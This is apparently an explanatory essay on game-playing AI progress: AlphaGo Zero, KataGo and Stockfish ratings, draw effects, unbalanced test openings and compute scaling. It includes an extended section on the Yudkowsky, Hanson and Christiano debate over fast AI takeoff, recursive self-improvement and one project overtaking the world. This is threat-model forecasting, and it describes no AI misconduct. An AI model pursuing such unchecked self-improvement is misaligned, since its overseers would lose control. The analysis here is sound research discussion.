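Once a program plays perfectly, its search can't find a better move. AlphaZero had not reached that point in Go, as its match results in the preprint show. The games could not end in a draw, so one color must have a forced win from the empty board, and a perfect player would never lose with that color. AlphaZero lost 19 games as White and 21 as Black, so it made mistakes with the winning color, whichever that is. Chess results are harder to interpret this way because two strong programs can draw most of their games whether or not they play perfectly. Frequent draws also leave a program fewer wins and losses to learn from.

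### Why self-play is not recursive improvement

In self-play, as in Good's argument, each improvement helps produce the next. In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky nevertheless took AlphaGo Zero as a sign of how fast AI can advance without self-improvement. The loop changes only the network's weights, while people wrote the learning rule, designed the network and the search, and supplied the rules of Go.

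To measure the effect of the network's design, which self-play cannot change, DeepMind trained four designs on the same set of self-play games and compared the resulting players. Replacing AlphaGo Lee's type of network with a residual network, in which layers can pass their input forward unchanged, added more than 600 Elo points. Using one network for both moves and evaluations, instead of two, added about another 600.

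AlphaZero used the same network architecture and learning method for chess, shogi and Go, so the design work did not have to start again for each game. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) calls it the first to show that a program can be both general and strong, though that generality came from its designers.

One part of AlphaGo Zero's setup, the search settings, did benefit from earlier runs. An automatic procedure tuned them using a network from a preliminary run, then retuned them for the 40-day run using the network from the three-day run. The procedure could adjust only the numbers in the search formula, so it could not produce a different search method.

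A system capable of recursive improvement could itself make changes like the residual network, and so raise the level at which its training flattens. The self-play curves do not show what would happen then, because the method stayed fixed throughout each run. They are therefore weak evidence about an intelligence explosion, whether AlphaGo Zero's rapid rise is used to argue for one or its later slowdown to argue against one.

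Stockfish 19 is a partial exception, since its training depends on another engine. Its developers rescored all of its training positions with a strong network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built on AlphaZero's method. Stockfish's small, fast network can therefore learn from evaluations that would take too long to compute during a game. The developers also changed the network's design and the training process for this release, so we can't tell from the gain over version 18 how much Leela contributed. One engine's output improved another, but people chose Leela and decided how to use its scores.

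Machine-discovered learning rules come closer to recursive improvement because they automate part of the research. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) called it an open question whether a machine could find alternatives to the basic concepts behind such rules. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) then presented DiscoRL, a machine-discovered rule that matched or beat the best existing ones on several sets of games.

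In DiscoRL, a second neural network, the meta-network, replaces the hand-written formula that training minimizes. The meta-network starts out random, so its first updates are useless. A large population of programs learns by the meta-network's rule, each in its own environment. The system measures their performance and calculates how to change the meta-network to improve it. The finished rule can then train new programs on new tasks.

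The team found one version of the rule using 57 Atari games and tested it on two collections of environments not used in the search. They found a second version using the Atari games and both collections. They then tried both versions on three other games, including the dungeon game NetHack and the puzzle game Sokoban. The rule became stronger as the researchers added more environments, and it also worked for networks much larger than those used to find it.

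DiscoRL automates the design of the learning rule, which people did for AlphaGo Zero. But the programs it trains only play games, so its results do not feed back into the search for rules. People wrote the procedure that adjusts the meta-network, chose the environments and built the software that runs hundreds of programs in parallel. To close the loop, a discovered rule would have to train a system that then finds better rules.

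DeepMind has also had language models do this kind of research by writing code, using a coding agent called AlphaEvolve. *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs* describes how AlphaEvolve searched for learning algorithms for games with hidden information, such as poker. The algorithms it found outperformed the best existing ones, and some relied on mechanisms that a human designer would be unlikely to think of. But they train game players, not the language models inside AlphaEvolve, so they do not make AlphaEvolve better at finding the next algorithm.

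## The dispute over what AlphaGo's rise shows

AlphaGo went from its first win over a professional to far beyond the best human in two years. Yudkowsky took this as evidence for a fast takeoff. The economist Robin Hanson disagreed in 2017, as did the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano in 2021. Both expected a slower takeoff. Much of the dispute is about how strong Go programs would have become without AlphaGo.

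### AlphaGo's matches

In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) described this as the first time a program had beaten a professional on the full-size board, a feat "previously thought to be at least a decade away". Fan won two of five informal games played at a faster pace, so AlphaGo was still beatable. The table lists this match alongside the later ones.

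| Date | Version | Result | Rating | Chips used in play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | AlphaGo Fan | 5–0 against Fan Hui | 3,144 | 176 graphics processors |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo Lee | 4–1 against Lee Sedol | 3,739 | 48 TPUs |
| January 2017 | AlphaGo Master | 60–0 against top professionals online | 4,858 | 4 TPUs |
| May 2017 | AlphaGo Master | 3–0 against Ke Jie | 4,858 | 4 TPUs |
| October 2017 | AlphaGo Zero | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master | 5,185 | 4 TPUs |

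The ratings come from Silver and colleagues.

Just before the Lee match, two public forecasting sites put AlphaGo's chance of winning at about 65%. Lee's win in the fourth game left some doubt even after the match. The policy researcher Miles Brundage gave a 90% chance that no human would defeat AlphaGo in 2017. In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, Brundage (2018) called this a "freebie in retrospect", but thought it might not have been obvious at the time.

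### Whether AlphaGo broke the trend

Handicap games give a rough record of the earlier trend. The weaker player starts with extra stones, and the number needed to make the game even measures the gap in skill. At the end of 1997, three Taiwanese trainee professionals each gave the leading program 11 stones, and only one of them won, according to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*. In March 2012, the program Zen beat Takemiya Masaki, a 9-dan professional, with a four-stone handicap. The British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs* quotes him as saying, "I had no idea that computer go had come this far." In June 2013, Zen beat another top professional with a handicap of three stones.

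Programs had gained about one stone a year since 1980, by Christiano's reading of Grace's 2013 report *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*. At that rate, if a four-stone handicap is worth three and a half stones, as computer-go.info assumes, Zen's win over Takemiya points to an even game in about September 2015. The three-stone win points to December 2015, three months before AlphaGo beat Lee. The close agreement is partly luck, because single wins are weak evidence and the British Go Association doubts that professionals took these exhibition games very seriously. Still, the record gives no reason to think that programs were decades away from the top.

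Before AlphaGo, forecasters disagreed about when Go programs would become superhuman. Rémi Coulom, who wrote the leading program Crazy Stone, expected it to take another decade. Michael Bowling, who had led the work on near-perfect poker, told Brundage in early 2015 that superhuman Go was at most five years away. In 2011, Hiroshi Yamashita had extended the trend line and predicted superhuman play within four years. He was off by about a year. But progress slowed after his forecast, and Brundage thinks anyone extending the trend again a year before AlphaGo's success would probably have changed the prediction.

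The clearer break from the trend came after AlphaGo passed the best humans. Christiano estimated its size in a 2021 written discussion with Yudkowsky and Ajeya Cotra, who also works on AI forecasting. Go programs had been gaining about 200 Elo points a year. AlphaGo Zero was rated about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. At that rate, the gain would have taken 16 years, but it took five, which put AlphaGo Zero 11 years ahead of schedule. At least two of those years came from using more hardware during play, and ratings based on self-play exaggerate the gaps at the top. Christiano's final estimate was still about ten years ahead of trend, double his initial estimate.

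Yudkowsky suspected that someone had chosen "stones" in hindsight because that unit made the record look smooth. Christiano answered that the graph dated from before AlphaGo and that he was using a stone as a fixed number of Elo points. That deals with the worry about hindsight, but the early part of the trend still relies on the poor data Grace described.

Money and hardware explain some of the break. In his February 2016 essay on AlphaGo, Brundage pointed out that the smallest version, with one graphics processor, was rated around 2,200, only slightly above Crazy Stone and Zen. The largest, with 280 graphics processors and 1,920 ordinary processors, was rated well over 3,000. The extra hardware alone had taken the program from amateur to professional strength. DeepMind also had 15 to 20 people on the project, while one or two people at Facebook had built Darkforest, a rival program that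 also used neural networks. Darkforest had gained two or three amateur ranks in a few months, so Go programs were already improving faster without DeepMind.

Better methods mattered too. One of AlphaGo's networks, playing without any search, won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source program, which ran 100,000 simulations per move. Silver and colleagues report that the best earlier network of this kind had won 11%. Under the Elo formula, those scores correspond to a gap of about 660 points, or more than three years of progress at the old rate.

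The chips used in play also drew less power over time. DeepMind (2017) puts their rated power at over 40,000 watts for the version that beat Fan and about 10,000 for the one that beat Lee, and AlphaGo Zero needed very little by comparison. But much of the spending had moved into training. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) cites an OpenAI estimate that AlphaGo Zero used 300,000 times as much compute as the largest AI experiment of six years earlier. So Go programs broke their trend in playing strength, but it is uncertain whether they broke the trend in strength for a given amount of money and compute, because nobody had spent comparable sums on Go before.

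### Yudkowsky's argument from AlphaGo Zero

In 2008, Yudkowsky and Hanson debated whether a single AI could "foom", meaning improve so fast that it overtook the rest of the world. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected something more like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, in which many people build on one another's inventions. As Yudkowsky describes that view, an AI would need a lot of accumulated knowledge and many specialized components from different companies before it could do well in any field.

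When AlphaGo Zero appeared, Yudkowsky argued on the site of MIRI, the research institute he co-founded, that it counted against Hanson. His argument has three premises:

1. Centuries of human Go knowledge proved dispensable. AlphaGo Zero discarded all of it and played better.
2. One laboratory with a simple design pulled ahead of everyone else. DeepMind did not need parts from a market of specialized suppliers, and AlphaGo Zero was simpler than the versions before it.
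3. Capability rose very fast without self-improvement. Within two years, programs went from never coming close to beating a professional to being so strong that DeepMind lost interest in playing people.

Yudkowsky concluded that the evidence favored fast gains even without considering recursive improvement, which had been central to his case in 2008. He had not predicted the speed of AlphaGo's rise and wrote that "reality held a more extreme position than I did".

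The evidence for these premises was mixed even in 2017. AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, but it rediscovered several of the standard corner sequences that professionals play before it came to prefer new ones, so human players had got a good deal right. AlphaGo Master, which did use human games and hand-made features, finished only 327 Elo points below AlphaGo Zero. Brundage notes that DeepMind's researchers also brought their own expertise in Go to the original design. The claim that no program had come close to beating a professional is true of games without a handicap, but programs had beaten professionals in handicap games in 2012 and 2013.

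Yudkowsky anticipated the objection that Go is a closed system, where a program can generate all the experience it needs, while some facts about the real world might take a long time to learn however fast the learner thinks. He replied that people had needed centuries to learn what AlphaGo Zero learned in three days, and that people learn facts from one another quite quickly, even facts that were hard to discover. If safety depended on AI being unable to do the same, he wanted that assumption written down and monitored.

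### Hanson's reply

Hanson replied that the 2008 debate was about how fast one system could improve relative to everyone else on a range of tasks about as wide as the whole economy, which is much broader than Go. AI had often made rapid progress in narrow fields, but average progress across all fields had been slow, and he had estimated that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates.

He accepted that AlphaGo Zero was an impressive new tool. But computer science already had simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as methods for sorting lists or fitting a line to data, and he learned little from one more about how many would be needed. Most useful software combines simple tools in complicated ways, and managing that complexity is usually the main difficulty, so a better design for one tool matters much less. He also doubted that finding the last missing tool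 would let its inventors overtake the world.

One reader of the reply objected that AlphaGo Zero was itself a case of complexity disappearing. Earlier Go programs had combined many hand-built parts, and DeepMind improved its program by removing them. One such case is compatible with Hanson's argument, but a series of them in increasingly broad systems would undermine it.

Hanson and Yudkowsky looked for different evidence. Hanson thought the most useful evidence would be how complex the broadest capable systems are, including the human brain. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* adds that examples of single large innovations that greatly improved a system could change his view, particularly evidence that human brains differ in important ways from other primate brains in their design. He also suggested tracking how quickly machines take over American jobs. Yudkowsky wanted to see whether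 AI could quickly absorb human societies' accumulated practical knowledge. General-purpose models have since provided evidence on both points.

### Christiano and Yudkowsky on Go and chess

Christiano accepted that Go programs had improved suddenly, but not that AI in general would. He attributed the jump in Go to "extremely little investment in playing better go". When few people work on a problem, a capable team with money can make years of progress at once. As a technology becomes more valuable, more people look for improvements, so large ones are less likely to remain undiscovered. AI would be valuable long before it could transform the economy, so he expected progress to be fairly smooth by then.

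Yudkowsky doubted that investors see that far ahead. He pointed out that even heavily traded markets had reacted late to Covid, and that far fewer investors can enter AI. He also thought the account of smooth progress came from hindsight, since he did not remember anyone in the field announcing, a year before AlphaGo, that programs were about to catch the professionals. Yamashita's forecast is a partial answer because it used only the public trend, although that trend looked less promising by 2015.

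In a related argument about what counts as a precursor, Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* quotes the point that AlphaGo broke the trend in Go even though most of its ingredients, such as its basic network mathematics and the TPUs, already existed. A system with 19 of the 20 necessary ideas may perform much less than 95% as well as one with all 20, so steady progress in the underlying technology does not guarantee steady progress in results. Christiano would answer that a crowded field finds the twentieth idea sooner, while the other 19 are still improving.

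Chess offered a test because people had worked on chess programs much harder and for longer than on Go programs. Christiano asked Yudkowsky to predict, without looking, whether the chess record showed a jump when neural networks arrived. Yudkowsky guessed there was a small jump for Deep Blue and another for the Alpha programs, but said he had no strong opinion and recalled nobody being surprised. Christiano then shared the Swedish rating list and admitted that it ended too early to settle the question.

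AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump worth ten or more years of progress on the Swedish association's list between 1984 and 2018. The largest, in 2008, was worth four years, and the move to faster computers caused part of it. Deep Blue could not have affected the list, because the association tested programs on standard hardware. When Stockfish adopted a neural network for evaluation in 2020, its rating rose noticeably, but by far less than ten years' worth of progress.

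DeepMind applied the same method, AlphaZero, to both chess and Go, which allows a closer comparison. In chess, AlphaZero led Stockfish by 50 to 100 Elo points. At the average historical pace of 43 points a year, that is between 1 and 2.5 years of progress, compared with Christiano's figure of ten years for Go. This fits his explanation, since the jump was much smaller in the game where more people had already been working. But chess engines may also have had less room to improve, and frequent draws shrink rating differences, so the comparison supports Christiano without showing that investment caused the difference.

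Their forecasts were closer than this argument suggests. Cotra pointed out that Yudkowsky thought AI might take anywhere from two hours to a couple of years to go from below human level to far above it, and Christiano expected roughly a couple of years. They disagreed about what would happen before then. Christiano expected AI that could improve itself slowly to arrive years before AI that could do so quickly. Yudkowsky expected a threshold, with little useful self-improvement below it and very fast self-improvement above. Christiano also conceded that if AI research by AI progressed as AlphaZero had, "it would happen extremely fast".

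The argument continued that November over EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari video games from only 100,000 frames of play. Yudkowsky thought it might contradict Christiano's view, because by one outside estimate an earlier DeepMind program would have needed four times as much experience. Christiano replied that learning efficiency on this task had probably improved fourfold, twofold and fourfold in successive years, and that few people were working on it. He said a major commercial application that came from a clever idea in an uncrowded field would seriously challenge his view. He agreed that his view depended on world-changing AI coming from mainstream work, with more people and money behind it than language models had in 2021.

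### How the predictions have fared

General-purpose models have been a poor match for Yudkowsky's claim that human knowledge is dispensable. Systems such as GPT, Claude and Gemini first learn to predict enormous amounts of text, which in the early models was nearly all written by people. Self-play could replace human examples in Go because the rules determine who won. Training these systems later on problems with checkable answers has the same advantage, but by then they have already learned from people.

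His related claim, that accumulated knowledge would not hold AI back for long, has held up much better. A model can now learn from a large part of what people have written over centuries in a single training run lasting months, which is close to what he had asked people to watch for. Knowledge that nobody has written down, or that requires slow experiments, could still hold AI back.

Hanson's expectation that broad ability would need many separately built tools has held up poorly. One training method gave the same model skills in translation, programming, law and medicine. Such models were unreliable at arithmetic in 2020 and were producing proofs of famous open problems in 2026. An estimate of centuries no longer looks reasonable. Most of these systems' complexity is in weights that training sets automatically. Engineers still add search tools, memory and other software around the model,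 which supports a weaker version of Hanson's claim.

So far he has been right that no single project would overtake everyone else. Several companies sell models of similar ability, and a new method at one of them usually reaches the others soon. Yudkowsky's picture of one laboratory pulling ahead described Go well for a couple of years, until open-source programs such as KataGo made superhuman play available to anyone with a suitable graphics card. It has not described general-purpose AI, where the simple design won, as he expected, but several well-funded groups could use it at once.

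Christiano's prediction about investment has held up best. The most capable systems came from work on language models, which was already prominent in 2021 and has since attracted far more people and money. No neglected project has overtaken them. Yudkowsky expected AI to have little economic use until it was nearly complete, and said in 2021 that GPT-3 had very few applications because it was "not quite right and not quite complete". People have since found many uses for models that still make mistakes, above all in programming. Yudkowsky had allowed for programming as an exception, saying that a much better version of Codex, OpenAI's early programming model, could become important in many parts of the economy.

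The speed of these gains fits both accounts. It supports Yudkowsky's premise that abilities can rise very fast before AI can improve itself unaided. But spending also rose very fast, which is how Christiano would explain the gains. Yudkowsky proposed a further test in 2021. If models built like GPT stopped improving until someone found a new architecture, he would count that as evidence that human brains differ from those of other primates in kind as well as size. This test is hard to score because he declined to say which changes would count as a new architecture, as he did not want to help anyone find them.

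By Christiano's argument, self-improvement should speed up gradually, because AI research is now a crowded and expensive field, like chess programming and unlike Go programming. Yudkowsky holds that crowding makes little difference if self-improvement barely works until the last necessary ability is in place. Neither the Go record nor the models released since have tested whether there is such a threshold.

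## Whether programs kept improving after passing humans, and at what cost

Chess engines kept gaining rating points after 2006, when the leading program first outranked every human. In March 2013 Houdini 3 led CCRL's list for fast games at 3320, according to the forum post *Merger of the Also-Rans and CCRL 40/4* (2013). By July 2021 Stockfish 14 led it at 3745, according to the blog post *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*. That is a gain of about 51 points a year, a little faster than the average of 43 as engines rose from beginner to champion level. But CCRL switched to a faster reference computer between those dates, so the gain reflects both better programs and better hardware.

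### Stockfish on a fixed computer

The Computer Chess Index (2026), a hobbyist rating list, removes the effect of hardware by running every version of Stockfish on the same Intel processor. It uses three time limits for each side: 8 seconds for the game plus 0.08 seconds per move, 60 seconds plus 0.6, and 144 seconds plus 1.12.

| Version | Released | Shortest limit | Middle limit | Longest limit |
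|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 9 | February 2018 | 3083 | 3289 | 3397 |
| Stockfish 11 | January 2020 | 3158 | 3383 | 3440 |
| Stockfish 12 | September 2020 | 3326 | 3488 | 3530 |
| Stockfish 14.1 | October 2021 | 3448 | 3579 | 3606 |
| Stockfish 16 | June 2023 | 3515 | 3607 | 3621 |
| Stockfish 18 | January 2026 | 3553 | 3627 | 3665 |

At the longest limit, Stockfish gained about 51 points a year from version 9 to version 12, and about 25 a year from version 12 to version 18. At the shortest limit, it gained about 94 points a year and then about 42 over the same periods. Better software alone therefore kept making engines stronger for years after they passed humans, though the pace roughly halved after 2020.

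The yearly averages don't show that progress was fastest in the middle of the period. Version 12, the first release to evaluate positions with a neural network, gained 90 points at the longest limit in under eight months, and another 76 points came in the next 14 months. The pace was only about 22 points a year before the switch, from version 9 to version 11, and it has been about 14 since version 14.1. So most of the apparent slowdown comes from the end of one large improvement.

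That improvement was much bigger in fast games, where version 12 gained 168 points. A likely reason is that a good evaluation reduces the need for search. With only a few seconds, the older version could not search far enough ahead to find what the network evaluated correctly at once, but with more time it could find some of it. The 130-point gain reported in Doggers's *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* falls between the Index's figures.

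The Index is too noisy for comparing one release with the next. It puts Stockfish 9 88 points above Stockfish 8 at the longest limit but only 10 above at the middle one. Over longer spans it agrees well with other lists. From version 12 to version 18, Stockfish gained 141 points on SCCT, another amateur list, and 135 on the Index at the longest limit. For the latest step, from 17.1 to 18, Rebel found a gain of 28 points in fast games in *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List*, compared with 29 on the Index. CCRL's ratings support the earlier pace. Stockfish gained 379 points there between version 3 (2013) and version 13 (2021), or a little under 50 a year.

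Stockfish also has closer rivals than its record suggests. On CCRL's September 2026 list for Fischer random chess, Banks listed an engine called Reckless at 4101, eight points above Stockfish 18, a difference within the margin of error.

### How draws shrink rating differences

The gains after 2020 would probably look larger if top engines drew less often. A draw gives each side half a point even when one of them played much better, so frequent draws pull every score toward 50%. If d is the share of games that end in draws and q is the stronger engine's share of the remaining games, then

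score = ½ + (1 − d) × (q − ½)

The Stockfish team's FAQ gives the example of a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws. The winner took 90% of the decisive games, which would be a lead of about 390 Elo points if there had been no draws. With the draws, the score is 58.5% and the lead is only 60 points.

The formula also limits how large a lead can be when most games are drawn. If 90% of games are drawn, an engine that never loses scores 55%, a lead of 35 points. If 98% are drawn, the largest possible lead is 7 points. Uski, in *Stockfish 17.1*, played versions 17 and 17.1 against each other from balanced openings, and 391 of the 400 games (about 98%) were draws. The older version won seven and lost two, too few decisive games to show that either is stronger.

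Engines used to draw less often. In November 2009, Rybka 3 led the CEGT list at 3192 and drew 32% of its games (Schüle, 2009, *CEGT*). Its opponents were on average 215 points weaker, which reduced the number of draws, but the same lead would bring far fewer wins at today's level of play. A contributor to the thread *ELO rating*, on the chess site Lichess, says that at three minutes per move, only engines rated more than 200 points below Stockfish lose to it even occasionally from a balanced position.

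### Why testers use unbalanced openings

Games between engines usually end in draws when they start from balanced positions, so testers start them from positions where White already has a large advantage. The two engines play each position twice, once with each color. If White is close to winning, the better engine may win as White and draw as Black, which gives it the pair by 1½–½.

Stefan Pohl, a tester in Berlin, made the most widely used set of these openings. He took the first six or eight moves of games between strong human players and kept the positions that a strong engine, KomodoDragon, thought were worth a little over one pawn to White. In Pohl, in *UHO 2022 Openings released*, the same two engines play 1,000 games from each of several sets:

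| Openings | Wins for Stockfish 14.1 | Draws | Wins for KomodoDragon 2.6 | Stockfish's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 90 | 897 | 13 | 27 |
| White ahead by 1.10–1.19 pawns | 340 | 575 | 85 | 91 |
| White ahead by 1.50–1.59 pawns | 456 | 271 | 273 | 65 |

With the same engines, computer and time limit, the measured lead more than tripled when the openings gave White a moderate advantage. The lead shrank again when White's advantage was larger, because whichever engine had White often won, so the engines often split the two games of a pair. Pohl recommends openings that lead to draws in about 45% to 60% of games.

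The unbalanced openings also reduce the number of games needed to compare engines. The additional wins and losses make scores vary more, but in Pohl's data the difference between the engines grew faster than that variation. Assuming the games are independent, a tester would need only about a third as many to be equally sure which engine was better. This reduction is useful because a successful change to Stockfish typically adds only half a point to two points. If half of the games are draws, it takes about 60,000 games to distinguish a two-point gain from zero with the usual 95% confidence.

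*New unbalanced openings are used in the SF-Framework* (Pohl, 2021) reports that Stockfish's developers adopted Pohl's unbalanced openings in August 2021, expecting draws in their tests to fall from about 90% to 50%. In June 2023, according to the Lichess thread, they stopped using balanced openings to compare releases because decisive games had become too rare to justify the computing time.

The drawback of this change is that developers now favor modifications that help in sharp, lopsided positions, which may not be the ones that help most in ordinary games. Some of the openings are also too lopsided to be useful. In a discussion on the project's site, *UHO openings contain many too imbalanced positions*, a contributor described matching Stockfish against a copy of itself that could search only half as many positions. The version with the larger search still lost 122 of 1,000 games. The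 contributor estimated that about a quarter of the openings were so bad for one side that even searching twice as many positions could not save the game.

The official figures for recent releases are higher than the Index's because they come from unbalanced openings. The Stockfish team reports a gain of up to 46 points for each of versions 17 and 18 over the version before it, or up to 92 points in total. On the Index, which uses balanced openings, the gain from version 16 to 18 was 38 points at the shortest limit, 20 at the middle one and 44 at the longest. The official total is about two to four and a half times as large, a range that includes the ratio in Pohl's experiment.

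The gain of up to 46 points for version 18 is also measured against version 17, skipping Stockfish 17.1. That release had already gained up to 20 points over version 17, so less than 46 was new in January 2026. "Up to" refers to the most favorable test. In late 2025, a development version close to the final release gained 45 points on one processor core and 40 on eight (Guier, 2025, *Stockfish 20251130 rocks!*).

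Pohl (2026) rates Stockfish 16 at 3811, Stockfish 18 at 3875 and Stockfish 19 at 3905 in long games from unbalanced openings. Each side gets 30 minutes plus five seconds per move on a single core. Version 19 gained 30 points over version 18 in seven months, compared with the official figure of "up to 44". From version 16 to 19, the average gain was about 29 points a year. A development version from October 2026 was nine points higher than version 19, a difference about the size of the error margin. These ratings show no sign that progress has stopped or even slowed since 2023.

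Whether these gains matter depends on the purpose of the comparison. Balanced openings show how often Stockfish 19 would beat Stockfish 16 in a normal game, which is hardly ever. Unbalanced openings are more useful for finding out whether engines still differ in skill. In Pohl's latest 27,000 games, Black won only 40, so nearly all of the difference between the engines came from how often they won with White and drew with Black.

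### Go since AlphaGo Zero

Go does not have this problem because its games almost never end in draws. KataGo's developers have published the results of several long self-play runs. One in June 2019 lasted 19 days. The next, from December 2019 to June 2020, reached the same level in 12 to 14 days, which the developers attribute to better training methods. After about five months of training, it was more than 700 Elo points ahead of the June 2019 run. At a 700-point gap, the weaker program would win about one game in 57.

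Volunteers have continued KataGo's training on their own computers since November 2020. The project has had 1,520 contributors and generated 106 million training games, more than 20 times as many as AlphaGo Zero played in its three-day run (KataGo, 2026). The strongest network with a reliable rating is the newest, so KataGo was still improving in late 2026, nearly a decade after AlphaGo beat the best human.

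Many of the advances came with larger or better-designed networks. A design introduced in January 2023 was about as strong as the largest earlier networks but ran faster. In August 2026 the project began using transformers, the type of network behind large language models, to generate its training games. The developers think the transformers are still weaker than they should be because of faults in the training, which they are trying to fix.

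KataGo's ratings exaggerate some of this progress. The networks play only each other. The rating games also give every network the same number of search steps instead of the same amount of time, which favors larger, slower networks. The project estimates that doubling a network's speed adds 150 to 250 Elo points. So a new network that is rated 200 points higher but runs half as fast would be about as strong as the old one on the same machine.

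### Rating gained per doubling of compute

Answers to the same question in chess vary widely. The most detailed test in the blog post *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* starts with Stockfish 8, rated 3302 when searching 17.5 million positions per move. It then halves the search twelve times, with a match at each step to measure the loss in strength. The loss varies erratically from step to step, but grouping the steps in fours shows a clear pattern.

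| Engine | Range of the test | Elo gained per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 8 | from 1903 to 2802 | about 225 |
| Stockfish 8 | from 2802 to 3205 | about 100 |
| Stockfish 8 | from 3205 to 3302 | about 24 |
| Komodo 9.3 | from 10 to 20 seconds per game | 144 |
| Komodo 9.3 | from 21 to 43 minutes per game | 51 |
| Stockfish 11 | from 10 to 20 seconds per game, 30 threads | 14 |
| Leela Chess Zero | from 15 to 30 seconds per game | 49 |
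| KataGo (Go) | doubling of speed | 150–250 |

The Komodo results come from fastgm, in *Doubling of time control*, who played 3,000 games at each step. Every doubling helped less than the one before: 144 points, then 133, 112, 101, 93, 73, 59 and 51. For Stockfish 11 and Leela, mmt, in *Time handicap tournament. LC0 and SF11*, used powerful computers and played 1,000 games with each engine. (Times in the table leave out the small amounts that players gain per move.)

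Stronger chess engines generally gain less from a doubling of processor time. A contributor to *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?* found that Komodo's gain fell to about 81 Elo points at a few seconds per move, while the gain for Gaviota, a weaker engine, levelled off at about 125.

Part of this decline comes from draws. Dann Corbit objected to the Komodo test because an engine obviously chooses better moves in an hour than in a second, and the extra draws may simply reflect more careful play. Stockfish 11 gained 14 points with twice the time, winning 60 games, losing 23 and drawing 917. Counting only the decisive games, it scored 72%, or a lead of about 165 points, although 83 games are a small sample. A contributor to the thread *what is the rating of engines when you do not count draws?* prefers to leave out draws because the gains then no longer shrink with longer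 thinking times, and may even grow.

Draws probably explain much less of the fall from 225 to 100 points in the Stockfish 8 test. Most of that range lies below the level of the top engine in 2009, when games were still often decisive. So the benefit of extra search seems to decline as a chess engine gets stronger, and draws make the decline look steeper near the top.

Attempts to extend these curves have gone badly. Kai Laskos, an experienced tester, had expected that once an engine reached about 3700 to 3800 on CCRL's scale, doubling its thinking time again would bring no gain and it would draw every game against itself. In 2020 a reader pointed out that Stockfish 12 had already reached about 3700 and had lost only 13 of 1,390 games. Laskos then withdrew the general rule in *Doubling of time control*. The gain depends on the openings, the opponents and how the rating method treats draws,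 so Laskos would no longer give a single number for it, or a general rating for a perfect engine.

### How much came from hardware

In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), Christiano offered prizes for an experiment to separate three sources of progress: faster computers, better software, and software that is better only because it suits faster computers. He proposed running a new engine on an old computer to find how little compute it needs to beat an old engine, and running the old engine on a modern computer to find how much more compute it needs to match the new one. If the new engine's advantage is much greater on modern hardware, part of its progress came from adapting to that hardware.

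The Stockfish 8 test is a version of the new-on-old experiment. With 1/256 of its starting compute, the engine was still rated 2802, close to Kasparov's peak. According to the post, processor speeds at the time imply that a 1997 home computer could have run Stockfish 8 at Kasparov's level. Programs on home computers didn't reach that level until about 2006, so with better software it could have been reached about ten years earlier. The estimate is rough because the old computers' small memory could have weakened Stockfish, while programmers could probably have made it run better on them.

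Testing old software on new hardware was harder. In an overnight match, a modern Stockfish won all 1,000 games against Rebel 6, a leading program of the 1990s, a result too lopsided to measure the gap in strength. The benchmarking post therefore compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. A good home processor became about eight times faster in those years, and giving Stockfish 3 eight times the compute recovered 189 Elo points. To draw level, it needed about 32 times the compute of Stockfish 13 (uncertainty range 30 to 35).

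The post compares those 189 points with two estimates of the gap between the versions. The 189 points are 50% of the 379-point gap in CCRL's ratings and 30% of the 631-point gap in the Stockfish team's own tests, where versions played only one another. The post therefore concludes that compute explains 30% to 50% of the progress in chess and algorithms explain the rest.

That calculation seems to overstate the share of hardware. Both gaps compare the two versions on equal hardware, so they include only the gain from software, and a faster computer would have added to it. If the faster computer was worth 189 points on top of the software's 379, hardware accounts for a third of the total. With the larger gap, it accounts for less than a quarter. Measured in doublings of compute, hardware contributed three and software five, so hardware's share is 38%.

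A broader study, *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022), attributes a larger share of improvement to computing power. It examined chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration, and found that computing power explained at least half of the improvement in each. Each unit of computing power had a tiny effect, but the amount used had grown by 38% to 145% a year since 1990, depending on the field. Spending grew more slowly than use because each unit also became much cheaper.

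The two results are closer than they look. A home processor that becomes eight times faster in eight years improves by only 30% a year, below the lowest growth rate in the study by Thompson and colleagues. They also count the algorithm changes needed to use more computing power, Christiano's third category, as part of computing power's contribution. Under that definition, some of what was counted as software in the Stockfish experiment would count as hardware.

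Stockfish 18 learned from more than 100 billion positions evaluated by Leela, but a test that counts only the compute used during play leaves out the compute that produced this knowledge. Christiano wanted to exclude knowledge produced by large computers, or at least measure its effect, because it could make human research look more productive than it was. This problem affects Stockfish 8 much less than Stockfish 13, because Stockfish 8 had no neural network.

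In Go, it is even harder to separate gains from software and gains from hardware. A reader of Christiano's post noted that KataGo, running on one processor core and trying a single line of play per move, reaches the rank of a strong amateur on an online server. Older programs could not reach that rank even on large clusters of computers. This apparently enormous software gain also depended on better hardware, because researchers could not have trained such a network on the computers of twenty years ago.

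### Converting rating points into compute

An Elo gain can be turned into an equivalent amount of compute if the gain per doubling is known:

compute multiple = 2^(Elo gain ÷ Elo per doubling)

Stockfish 3 gained 189 points from eight times the compute. That is three doublings, so each was worth 63 points. At that rate, the 379-point gap on CCRL corresponds to about six doublings, or 64 times the compute. The 631-point gap from the team's own tests corresponds to ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the compute.

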